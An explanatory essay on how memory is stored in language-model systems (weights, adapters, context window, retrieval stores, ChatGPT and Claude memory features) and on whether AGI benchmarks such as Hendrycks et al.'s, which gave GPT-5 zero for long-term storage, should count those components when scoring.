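# What counts as the system when AI memory is scored: weights, context window or external store

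## Where can a language model keep what it learns?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Chat assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Researchers often score these systems for memory, and the score depends heavily on which parts of the system they count.

Information can sit in four places. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds, and they normally don't change while the model is in use. The context window is the text and other input that the model can attend to at one time. An external store is a set of files or a database outside the model. Product memory is a built-in feature that saves information about a user and supplies it in later sessions. A session here means one continuous exchange. When it ends, the context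 window empties unless something carries text forward.

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday, "I've moved to 14 Alder Road." On Wednesday, in a new session, the user asks for help with a delivery form. For the right address to appear, something must have recorded it on Monday, kept it until Wednesday and used it in the answer. How that happens, who does the recording and what resources it takes vary considerably with where the address is stored.

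### Weights and adapters

Training stores what a model learns in its weights. The developer runs the model over a body of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without looking it up. An address from Monday's conversation could get into the weights the same way, but only if someone trained the model on that conversation.

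Reading from the weights is fast and takes little compute, but writing to them is difficult. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build software around models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write that updating a single fact means retraining the model, editing the weights that bear on that fact, or patching the behaviour with further training. All of these methods can disturb other abilities. One set of weights also serves millions of users, with no separate place for each user's information. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory designs, Du (2026) adds that nobody can readily locate a user's birthday in the weights, and that methods for removing a fact are still immature. For these reasons, Du observes, most deployed systems keep such facts in stores that people can inspect.

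The makers can also train models on conversations, which is a slow way to get information into the weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026, the company may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education accounts. Training would take too long to help by Wednesday. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 with knowledge that stopped in August. Training on many people's chats is also not a dependable way to keep one person's address.

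Downes (2026) argues in *What is agent memory?* that continuous training is impractical because it takes too much energy and computing power. Downes contrasts this with people, in whom learning never stops and "the model is the memory".

A developer can train far fewer weights by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer now uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The developer trains only B and A, saves them as a small file, and can load a different file for each user.

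With an adapter trained on Monday's conversation, the assistant could in principle give the address on Wednesday even if it wasn't in the context window. A database stores the address as a line of text that someone can find, correct or delete, and the line affects an answer only after a search copies it into the context window. An adapter contains no such line, and while loaded it alters the arithmetic behind every answer, including those unrelated to addresses. Removing the whole adapter is easy, but removing one address from an adapter that has learned a thousand facts is about as hard as removing it from the original weights.

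### The context window, and why each session starts blank

Later in the Monday session, the assistant can repeat the address without any training. The software around the model keeps a transcript and supplies it to the model at every turn. The model connects the later question with the earlier sentence through attention, a mechanism that computes how strongly each piece of text bears on the others. Nobody has to decide what to save, because everything in the transcript is available.

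A context window holds a limited amount of text, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhou and colleagues trace the growth of context windows from about 2,000 tokens to more than 100,000, and in August 2025 OpenAI set the limit for GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT at 196,000. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. Models also recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material near either end.

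When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. Du calls the gradual damage from repeated summaries "summarization drift" and gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day. Within a week, its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction mentioned only once, on the first day, is the kind of detail that disappears.

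The end of the session is more drastic, and Du's notation shows why. At each step t the system receives an input x and produces an action a, which may simply be a reply:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model, θ its weights, M the memory, R the operation that reads from M, and U the operation that updates it. The current goals are g, feedback from the environment is o, and any reward signal is r. M has a time subscript and θ does not, which means that a conversation changes the memory but not the weights.

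For an unmodified model with no store attached, M is only the contents of the context window. A new session empties the window, and θ is the same as it was before the user wrote anything on Monday, so the model receives Wednesday's request without the address. It can ask for the address or guess, and a more capable model would do no better because the address is in neither θ nor the input.

### External stores and the harness

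What a language model learns can also be kept as text in an external store, outside the model. The usual way to use that text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the store and places the results in the context window before the model answers.

On Monday the software splits the conversation into passages, converts each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embedding with the original text. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. On Wednesday the software converts the new request in the same way, finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings, and copies their text into the context window alongside the request. The model then answers as though the user had just supplied the address, with its weights unchanged. Zhou and colleagues describe this as turning a problem of recall into one of recognition, because the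 model can use a fact in its context window instead of having to produce it from its weights.

Du notes that embedding-based stores scale to millions of records, and that the difficulty lies in returning the useful ones. The user's own words often make a poor search query. The request "Help me with this delivery form" has little in common with the stored record "I've moved to 14 Alder Road", so some systems have the model rewrite the request before searching, or run several searches and merge the results. Passage size also matters, because a single sentence can lose the context that explains it, while a whole session can make the relevant line hard to find. If the store also holds the user's address from two years ago, both addresses will match, and the software needs a rule that prefers the newer record. A conventional database with a field marked "address" avoids much of this, but only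 if someone has created that field.

With an external store, each question requires a search, adds a short delay and uses tokens for the retrieved text. The store can be far larger than any context window. Reece (2026), a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reported a 7 MB folder of memory files, all small text documents. At about four characters to a token, that is roughly 1.75 million tokens, or nine times the 196,000-token limit mentioned above, so only part of the folder could fit in such a window at once.

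The software that does the saving, searching and copying is part of the harness (or scaffold), which is everything around a model that manages its context, tools and stores. The model only produces output, so if that output contains a command to save an address, the harness has to carry it out. The harness also divides the limited space in the context window among retrieved memories, tool descriptions, instructions and the model's own working.

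Du distinguishes three ways of deciding what gets saved. Under heuristic control, the developer sets fixed rules, such as storing every message and deleting it after 90 days. Such rules are predictable, but they treat a new address and a passing joke alike. Under prompted self-control, the harness gives the model commands for saving and searching, and the model decides when to use them based on its instructions and the conversation. Du's standard example is MemGPT, a research system that moves text between the context window and two outside stores, much as an operating system moves data between working memory and disk. Under learned control, developers train the model to store, retrieve, summarise and discard information well by rewarding success on tasks. That training is expensive, and Du warns that a model that has learned to forget could delete something important.

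### Product memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Product memory works in much the same way, but the assistant's maker runs it and provides it as part of the assistant. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 with a small share of users. The dated updates to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) and the release notes show which memory features ChatGPT had by October 2025.

| Date | Memory feature in ChatGPT | Users |
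|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Saved memories: a list of details that the user asks ChatGPT to keep or that it picks up itself | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise |
| 10 April 2025 | Use of all past chats, in addition to the saved list | Plus and Pro |
| 3 June 2025 | A lighter version that uses recent chats | Free |
| 22 August 2025 | Project-only memory, which keeps a project's chats apart from the rest | Users who create projects |
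| 25 September 2025 | Pulse, a daily briefing based on memory and chat history | Pro, on phones |
| 15 October 2025 | Automatic ranking of saved memories, so that the list does not fill up | Plus and Pro, on the web |

A paying user's new address could therefore come back on Wednesday through either the saved list or the chat history, but neither was dependable. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its June 2026 redesign, acknowledges that saved memories needed strong cues, such as an explicit "remember", and tended to go out of date. The chat-history feature of April 2025 was the first version of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that goes through past conversations and composes a memory from them. It supplemented the saved list but was never good enough to replace it. The release notes did not announce until January 2026 that ChatGPT could more reliably find specific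 details in old chats.

The 2026 version is built on dreaming, a process that draws on many conversations, needs no explicit request, and revises its results as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed after the trip to say that the user went. OpenAI reports that, on tests it designed, this version is better than earlier ones at recalling facts about the user and handling the passage of time. It gives no price for the service, but says that recent work cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, and that it could not offer them a version that met its standard until then.

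ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It does not search the chat history for every reply, and OpenAI cautions that memory does not retain every detail. To remove the Alder Road address, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat that first mentioned it, and any file or connected source that contains it. Deleting only the chat can leave the saved memory in place.

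Claude adopted a similar arrangement later. From August 2025 it could search past chats, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. A memory feature added after that summarised a user's conversations every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the present version, which dates from 25 August 2026. Claude now saves topics during the conversation as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Chat shares these files with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, is not included, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*.

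An address mentioned on Monday could thus be saved before the session ended. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers. It also names some things Claude never saves, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, but home addresses are not among them. Claude can also search paying users' old conversations. Anthropic identifies this search as RAG, and it appears in the chat as a tool call. In the older version of memory, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary, but in the new one the saved entry remains until the user deletes it separately.

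Both companies describe these features as supplying context for a conversation. Anthropic also lets users export their memory as text and import memories from rival assistants, an option it labels experimental. None of this requires changing the weights, because the address is stored outside the model and re-enters through the context window.

### Four boundaries for a memory score

To score the Wednesday answer, a tester must decide what counts as the assessed system, meaning everything that is allowed to contribute to an answer and receives credit for it. The tester can draw the boundary between that system and outside help in four main places.

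Under the weights-only boundary, a system gets credit only for what it has written into its weights since the information was presented. Under the model-with-context boundary, it also gets credit for earlier material kept in the context window or put back into it, as when the tester pastes Monday's transcript above Wednesday's question. The product boundary adds the memory features the maker ships with the model. The harness boundary adds any store and software the tester or developer attaches.

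| Source of the address on Wednesday | Weights-only | Model-with-context | Product | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the system changed after Monday's message | Credit | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Monday's transcript, still in the window or pasted back | No credit | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| The maker's own memory feature | No credit | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| A database that the tester attached | No credit | No credit | No credit | Credit |

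Product memory and attached databases also deliver their text through the context window. A test that counts either one as part of the system also credits the system with saving and retrieving that text, work the tester does by hand when pasting in a transcript. Some designs, including adapters, don't fit neatly into one of these categories.

The choice of boundary matters most for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it beyond the present session, which Wednesday's request calls for. In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish this from working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in active attention, which the assistant uses when it repeats the address ten minutes after hearing it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. In October 2025 it gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storage,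 when ChatGPT already had saved memories and chat history.

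## Why did GPT-5 score zero for long-term memory?

GPT-5 scored zero mainly because the tester must ask the questions in a new session, when the earlier material is no longer in the context window, and must switch off external tools. GPT-5's weights stay the same while people use it, so the unaided model has nowhere to keep the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these conditions because they regard long context windows and searchable stores as ways of covering for a missing ability, and they want to know whether the model has the ability itself. That is reasonable to measure, but they apply the idea unevenly, and their rule on external tools doesn't mention ChatGPT's built-in memory feature.

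The memory test is part of a larger test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base the larger test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They score ten broad abilities at 10 points each, and a system that gets all 100 counts as AGI. The three abilities that concern memory are working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Retrieval is how fluently and accurately a system can access what it already knows. Someone who can't name a colleague they met yesterday may never have stored the name, or may have stored it but be unable to recall it.

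### The nine memory tests

The 10 points for storage cover three kinds of memory. Associative memory (4 points) is the ability to link previously unrelated things, meaningful memory (3 points) is memory for the gist of a story or event, and verbatim memory (3 points) is exact recall.

| Kind | Subtest | Points | What the system might have to do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Cross-modal association | 2 | Match a voice or a face to the right name |
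| Associative | Personalisation adherence | 1 | Keep to a user's style preferences without a reminder |
| Associative | Procedural association | 1 | Encrypt a message with a cipher it learned by name |
| Meaningful | Story recall | 1 | Explain the plot of a 3,000-word story |
| Meaningful | Movie recall | 1 | Explain why the characters in a film acted as they did |
| Meaningful | Episodic context recall | 1 | Summarise last week's conversations with the user |
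| Verbatim | Short sequence recall | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a short proof |
| Verbatim | Set recall | 1 | List 10 to 20 words it saw earlier |
| Verbatim | Design recall | 1 | Redraw a labelled circuit diagram |

The tester first presents the material. The system then goes through other experiences, "48 hours' worth" in most examples and a week's worth for user preferences and one of the procedures. Finally, the tester opens a new session with external tools disabled and asks the questions.

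In one item the user remarks, "I now weigh 160 lbs not 155 lbs but am the same height". After a week's worth of experiences, the tester asks the system to calculate the user's body mass index, and it has to use the new weight. Another item asks, "Did I talk to you about X before or after Y?" A third, "Please recall the address I mentioned earlier today", is nearly the same as the Alder Road case, but with a gap of hours instead of two days.

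A model that nobody uses for two days processes nothing, so a tester who needs 48 hours' worth of experiences has to fill the gap with other material. The paper gives no conversion into tokens. If the filler were continuous speech at 150 words a minute for 32 waking hours, it would come to 288,000 words, or roughly 380,000 tokens. That is about twice the context window that ChatGPT gave GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025, so the original material would have dropped out of the window even if the tester had never opened a new session.

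Only set recall has a numerical pass mark. The system must name at least 90% of the items on the list, and at least 90% of the items it names must have been on it. If the list has 20 words, a system that names 18 of them plus 2 wrong ones just passes. A third wrong word lowers the second figure to 86%, and the system fails. The grader has more discretion on the other subtests. For instance, a summary of a story should get the major plot points, motives and conflicts right, but the wording doesn't matter. The authors accept that different people may give different scores, because they specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions with an answer key.

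### The published scores

These are the results from October 2025, with 10 points available in each row.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
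| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Some accounts give GPT-5 a total score of 58. That figure comes from the first version of the paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues listed working memory as 5 in the summary table and 4 in the detailed one. Later versions use 4, for a total of 57, and the score for long-term memory storage is zero in every version.

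The authors report storage scores of 0 out of 4, 0 out of 3 and 0 out of 3 for both models, and comment that neither has "appreciable" ability. They don't list results for the nine subtests or describe individual attempts. There may have been little to describe, because an unaided model in a new session can only guess, so anyone who knows how it works can predict the result without running the test. By contrast, finding GPT-5's reasoning score of 7 required giving it problems to solve.

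GPT-5 scored points on the other two memory measures, so its failure was specific to long-term memory. It earned both of the points for working memory in text. For retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency, on tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts. So it could handle text in front of it and draw on what it had learned in training, though not reliably, but it could not add to that knowledge.

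Other researchers have since reused the published scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines them with geometric means, which penalise a very low score much more heavily than an ordinary average does. GPT-5's working-memory results, converted to percentages, are 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for images and 50 for tasks that mix them. Their ordinary average is 43.8. Their geometric mean is 1.9, and it would be 0 if the paper did not replace the 0 for sound with a tiny positive number. Under a formula like this, whether one disputed score is set at 0 or 3 can determine most of the total.

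*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weighting of the ten scores, under which a system could earn 9 points for speed while unable to retain anything between sessions. *A Definition of AGI* also warns that a system with a total of 90 and nothing for storage would have a form of "amnesia", and it recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### The case against long context and search

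Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system's use of a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. Both of their main examples concern memory.

In the first, a long context window takes the place of storage. A model might appear to know a project, for example, because a programmer gives it the entire codebase at the start of every session. The authors object that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks.

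Those objections are about performance, and on their own they don't justify a rule against long context. If a transcript stops working after a week of experience, a test that covers a week will show it, and the system will lose points without a special rule. If context windows became cheap and dependable enough to last a month, the objections would be much weaker.

A better reason is that the scheme already credits the context window under working memory and the reading of long documents, where the authors say GPT-4's small window held it back and GPT-5 made up the shortfall. If a transcript pasted back into the window also earned points for storage, a system would be credited twice for one ability, and nobody could tell from the score whether it had learned anything. According to the testing note, a new session is required because the aim is to test long-term storage and not working memory.

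In the second example, RAG substitutes for reliable recall. To earn the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, a model without tools must give false answers to fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's very specific factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. With a search engine, the same model avoids many of those errors, although its own recall is no better.

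According to Hendrycks and colleagues, RAG hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably access the fixed knowledge in its weights, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its own experiences. They concede that RAG can also search private documents, but say it still only retrieves facts from a database and can't replace the integrated memory that real learning requires.

The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. A database of past chats is lasting and updatable, and it holds private experiences, so what it lacks must be integration. That lack can matter. In one test item, a user has asked the system to "always use the Oxford comma". If the user requests a cover letter a week later without mentioning commas, a search based on the wording of the request could easily miss the instruction. A system that had absorbed the preference would apply it without searching. But a tester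 can check for that difference directly, by seeing whether the commas appear. A store that passed such checks week after week would be hard to dismiss merely because it was a database, and researchers who want to test the whole system would give it the points.

Reynolds disagrees with the definition about weights but describes current models much as it does, saying they use large context windows or outside retrieval to "fake persistence".

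### What would earn the points

The paper suggests that a long-term memory system might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that "continually adjusts model weights to incorporate experiences", so a model need not rewrite its original weights. An adapter is a separate file, so being separate from the original model can't be what disqualifies a store. The relevant difference seems to be that an adapter affects every answer the model gives. The paper mentions the adapter as a possibility and doesn't specify whether another kind of module would qualify.

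Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott, of the online publication AI Frontiers, similarly consider long context impractical over weeks or months. They think a dedicated solution is essential, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates". They say long-term memory is the only gap in GPT-5's profile that needs a breakthrough, one about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the other gaps.

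Khoja also gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Storage is worth 10 points, so a system that scores zero on it can't exceed 90, and a score above 95 requires more than half of those points. Whether the forecast comes true therefore depends on what graders agree to count as a solution to the storage test.

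### Did the authors apply the rule consistently?

The testing note requires testers to disable external tools and gives internet search as its example. It is unclear whether this rule covers product memory. A search engine brings in information the system never encountered, whereas ChatGPT's saved memories hold what the user told ChatGPT and are built into the product.

The authors state that GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, a ChatGPT setting that switches between quick answers and longer reasoning depending on the question. This suggests that they tested it at least partly in the ChatGPT app. The app already had saved memories and chat history by then, but the authors don't say whether these features were on.

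ChatGPT's memory features were probably off, or else the scoring excluded what they recalled. Saved memories are meant to hold details such as a lasting preference about commas, and a user can ask ChatGPT to remember a phone number. With the features on, a zero for verbatim memory would be surprising, though possible, because saved memories were unreliable at the time and a strict grader might have found them too erratic to earn a point. Either way, the zero accurately describes GPT-5 working unaided, but it is poor evidence of what ChatGPT could remember for its users that October.

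The scores for images and sound follow a different rule. GPT-5 received 2 of the 3 points for generating images and video, all 4 for recognising speech, and 2 of the 3 for the quality of its voice. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered to developers in August 2025 took in text and images but produced only text, so separate models in ChatGPT very likely did the drawing, listening and speaking, although the authors don't identify them. If so, 8 of GPT-5's 57 points went to components that OpenAI had connected to it, and the scoring counted the whole product as the system for images and speech but only the weights for storage.

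The authors justify including image generation by treating the finished picture as a proxy for imagination, while accepting that a computer produces it differently from a person. By the same reasoning, a correctly recalled address could serve as a proxy for memory, however the system produced it.

One of the knowledge tests is even harder to reconcile with the rule. It is worth 1 point and covers current affairs, with questions such as who the president of the United States is, and its instructions leave search tools on. People can answer such questions because they have stored news as it happened. A model with frozen weights can't do that, so it looks the answer up. The authors say this kind of search masks the absence of an updatable memory, yet they allow it here.

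### Is chain of thought a workaround too?

GPT-5 in "Auto" mode sometimes writes out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. One early critic of the definition asked why this doesn't also count as a contortion, since the model is using its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The question affects a good part of GPT-5's total, because GPT-5 scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-4, which had no such reasoning mode, scored 0.

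The critic argued that expense can't determine what counts as a workaround, because training a language model is itself enormously expensive, and by that standard every score would be zero. The critic accepted that a test without tools can be useful, but saw no stated principle for deciding which parts of a system to turn off.

The authors could reply that they need no general rule against workarounds, only a clear idea of what each test is for. A reasoning test is meant to show whether the system can get from the premises to the conclusion, and people also do that by working through the steps. A storage test is meant to show whether the system has kept something since an earlier session, which a written record would do for it. For the same reason, a psychologist giving a memory test lets people think as long as they like but doesn't let them bring notes. The scheme also penalizes chain of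 thought in the speed tests, where thinking time counts against the system and GPT-5 got only 3 points.

This reply would be harder to extend to product memory, though. A chain of thought and a saved memory are both text that the system produces for its own later use, and they differ mainly in how long the text lasts and where the software keeps it. To exclude the saved memory, the authors must also assume that a record outside the weights isn't part of the system being tested.

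The critic rejected that premise, using the example of an alien species from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Each animal is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts by sound and forms a single intelligent person. Testing the animals one at a time would miss that person. An AI might likewise consist of several parts that are unimpressive separately, and a test that turns some of them off could give a low score to a generally intelligent system. A low score under these rules therefore can't settle whether a language model with a database is generally intelligent, though the example doesn't show that it is.

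### No official scores for later models

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Anyone may apply the protocol to a newer model, but they had published no official update there, and the two zeros are not evidence about the systems people use now.

The lack of newer scores became more noticeable in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with proposed tests for general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

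One result in that review shows why a new storage score would need to describe the set-up precisely. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with connecting software that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests.

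## Why do others want the whole system tested?

Researchers at Google DeepMind would test an assistant with its memory features on. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose rating what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. On that view, it makes no difference whether the assistant recalls the Alder Road address from changed weights or from a saved file. Their argument is persuasive for features that a company builds into its product, but weaker for a database that a tester attaches. There are also good reasons to test the parts separately.

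### What DeepMind counts as memory

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, learning, memory and reasoning, and two (problem solving and social cognition) combine the others. For each faculty, testers would give the same range of unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of those adults the system outperforms. The paper illustrates this only with three hypothetical systems, so there is no DeepMind score to compare with GPT-5's zero.

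Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to keep track of information over time. A tester can measure how much a system remembers, for how long, and how accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory and long-term storage as two kinds of memory, but Burnell and colleagues regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share. They instead sort memories by content: facts, events, skills, and intentions such as buying milk on the next trip to the shop. They also count forgetting as an ability. An assistant that hasn't forgotten a user's old address may enter it on a form even though it has also saved the new one.

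The test is neutral about mechanism, but it is still hard for a frozen model. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, and they think an AI system should be able to retain new knowledge over time. An unaided model that receives Wednesday's request in an empty window would fail their test too. The two groups disagree about ChatGPT with its saved memories switched on.

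### Why not test the model alone?

One reason is practical. Burnell and colleagues expect the core model to become harder to isolate, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the components may not be easy to separate. For instance, outsiders can't confirm which components account for GPT-5's points for images and speech.

For memory, though, separation was easy in October 2025. Developers could use GPT-5 without ChatGPT's saved memories, so a tester could have run the same word list with and without them. Separation may become harder if developers train models to manage their own stores. Removing the store would then create a situation that didn't occur in training, and a low score might partly reflect the disruption. Whole-system tests also have a problem with secrecy. When nobody outside the company knows which components produced an answer, the score describes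 a product on a particular day, and an unannounced change to the memory software could alter the score even if the model stayed the same.

Burnell and colleagues also argue that model-only results misrepresent how a system performs when people use it with all its components. GPT-5's score of zero fits this complaint. But a whole-system score describes only one of the many setups in which people use a model. ChatGPT's memory features differed between paying and free users, and a company building its own software on GPT-5 could have had no memory feature or a much better one.

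This argument is also hard to reconcile with the purpose the paper gives cognitive tests, which is to help explain failures and suggest improvements. The paper says they are no substitute for trying a system out in the job it is meant to do, which is how it thinks deployment decisions should be guided. Explaining a failure usually means examining the system's parts separately. If the assistant puts the wrong address on the form, the software may never have saved the new one, the search may have missed it, or the model may have ignored it. The score for the whole system would be the same in all three cases, but a tester can distinguish them by inspecting the store and then pasting the right record into the context window by hand.

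Their remaining argument is that the human brain is also modular, with systems that have different but interconnected functions. Nobody excludes the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, when scoring a person's memory. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a memory component is cheating simply because it is a component. But Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an adapter, so that is not their objection.

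The brain's modularity is also a reason to test functions one by one. Burnell and colleagues note that in people, learning skills can be separated from learning facts, which psychologists could discover only by testing the two separately. The comparison with the brain also gives more support for counting some memory features as part of the system than others. ChatGPT comes with its saved memories, much as a person brings the same brain to every test, but a database that a tester connects just for the test is more like something handed to the person on arrival.

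### The calculator and the search engine

Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate the whole system, "including any built-in tools or modules". They acknowledge two difficulties with this.

If the harness counts, the intelligence credited to a model depends on the software around it. Critics compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the harness's effect can be. Crediting the model and harness together avoids the odd conclusion, but it makes models harder to compare.

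Much then depends on the meaning of "built-in", which the paper does not define. Suppose a tester connects a database to a model and the system recalls the address. The database is an attachment, so it is doubtful whether the system should get credit. If the model's maker later buys the same software and ships it as a standard feature, the database becomes built in and the same recall earns full credit, although the software saves and finds the address in the same way as before. It is easy to check which features a company ships, but that choice is a commercial decision and a poor guide to ability.

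The other difficulty is that access to tools can change what a test measures. The paper's example is a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. That is plainly right, but it is hard to reconcile with rating only what a system accomplishes, because the objection is to how the system got the date, even though the date is correct.

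Their own definition of memory suggests a rule for what to count, although they don't draw this conclusion. To keep track of information over time, a system has to have kept it. An assistant that looks up the date of a battle is finding information that other people kept, whereas one that retrieves the user's address from a file it saved on Monday kept the information itself. A rule based on this difference would exclude web search and include product memory, without requiring anyone to decide whether text in a file is inferior to numbers in weights. Good test material would also help, since searching the web is no use for recalling 20 words that the tester picked that morning.

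The problem remains for established facts, and for these Burnell and colleagues rely partly on model-only testing. The useful existing benchmarks they cite for world knowledge include SimpleQA Verified, whose title describes it as a measure of "parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge held in the weights.

Their general remedy is to give human participants the same tools as the AI system. They present this as a minimum and say each test will need separate thought. Equal tools make the comparison fairer, but it still doesn't test memory, because if the people in the history test also have a search engine, the result shows who searches better.

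### Twenty words and a notebook

Hendrycks and colleagues' list-recall task is a useful example. The tester presents 20 words on Monday and asks for them in a new session on Wednesday. In the version with notes, people may copy the words into a notebook and consult it, and the AI system may save them to a file and read it back. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that an average person remembers 7 words after two days, the AI system has frozen weights, and its software saves and finds the file correctly.

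| Who has notes on Wednesday? | Person's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Only the AI system | 7 | 20 |
| Only the person | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

The two middle rows are unfair because they compare a memory with a written record, which equal tools are meant to prevent. The last row is fair, but both sides get everything right.

That expectation is realistic for people, at least over a short delay. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) reports two experiments with 40 students each. The students saw 20 unrelated words for five seconds each and typed them into a document as they appeared. They then counted backwards in threes for 30 seconds before reproducing the list with their own copy in view. Across two lists in each experiment, they averaged between 19.93 and 20 words.

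Such scores are too close to perfect for DeepMind's method to rank an AI system meaningfully against people. An average of 19.93 among 40 people means they missed three words in total, so at least 37 of them had a perfect list. An AI system that recalled all 20 words would outperform at most 3 people, or 7.5%. If it missed one word, it would do worse than at least 37. The tester could treat ties differently, but the ranking would still depend on a few missed words.

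Those slips often happen because people take notes badly. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, read lists of 2 to 10 letters to 114 students at about one letter per second, and let them use pen and paper in half the trials. Notes helped with lists of six letters or more, but the students still made mistakes. Morrison and Richmond also describe an earlier experiment by Risko and Dunn, in which about two-thirds of the errors on trials with notes came from wrong or incomplete copying, and about a third from misreporting what was on the page.

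Letting both a student and software take notes doesn't give them equivalent tools, partly because they record at different speeds. A student who has one second to write each letter can fall behind, while software can save a whole transcript without miscopying a word.

Testing with notes on both sides also hides the difference shown in the first row of the table. A person with a notebook still has a memory. Magen and Tomer-Offen showed this in a third round, in which the students typed out 48 words and then lost access to the list. Half of them knew this would happen, and the others expected to keep the list. Those who expected to keep it recalled far fewer words, but they had not forgotten everything. In the first experiment's recognition test, they said "yes" to 68% of the words that had been on the list and 20% of words that hadn't, compared with 85% and 11% for the students who knew they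 would need to remember.

A frozen model in a new session, with its file removed, could not tell the old words from the new ones, so it would say "yes" to both about equally often, whether or not anyone had warned it. For the students who had relied on their notes, the two rates differed by 48 percentage points. That was only minutes after they had seen the words, and the gap would presumably shrink over two days, but it is the kind of retention that GPT-5 lacked. A tester who wants to know whether a system learns from experience needs the version without notes, and should tell human participants beforehand that they won't have any, because otherwise the test will understate what people can remember when they try.

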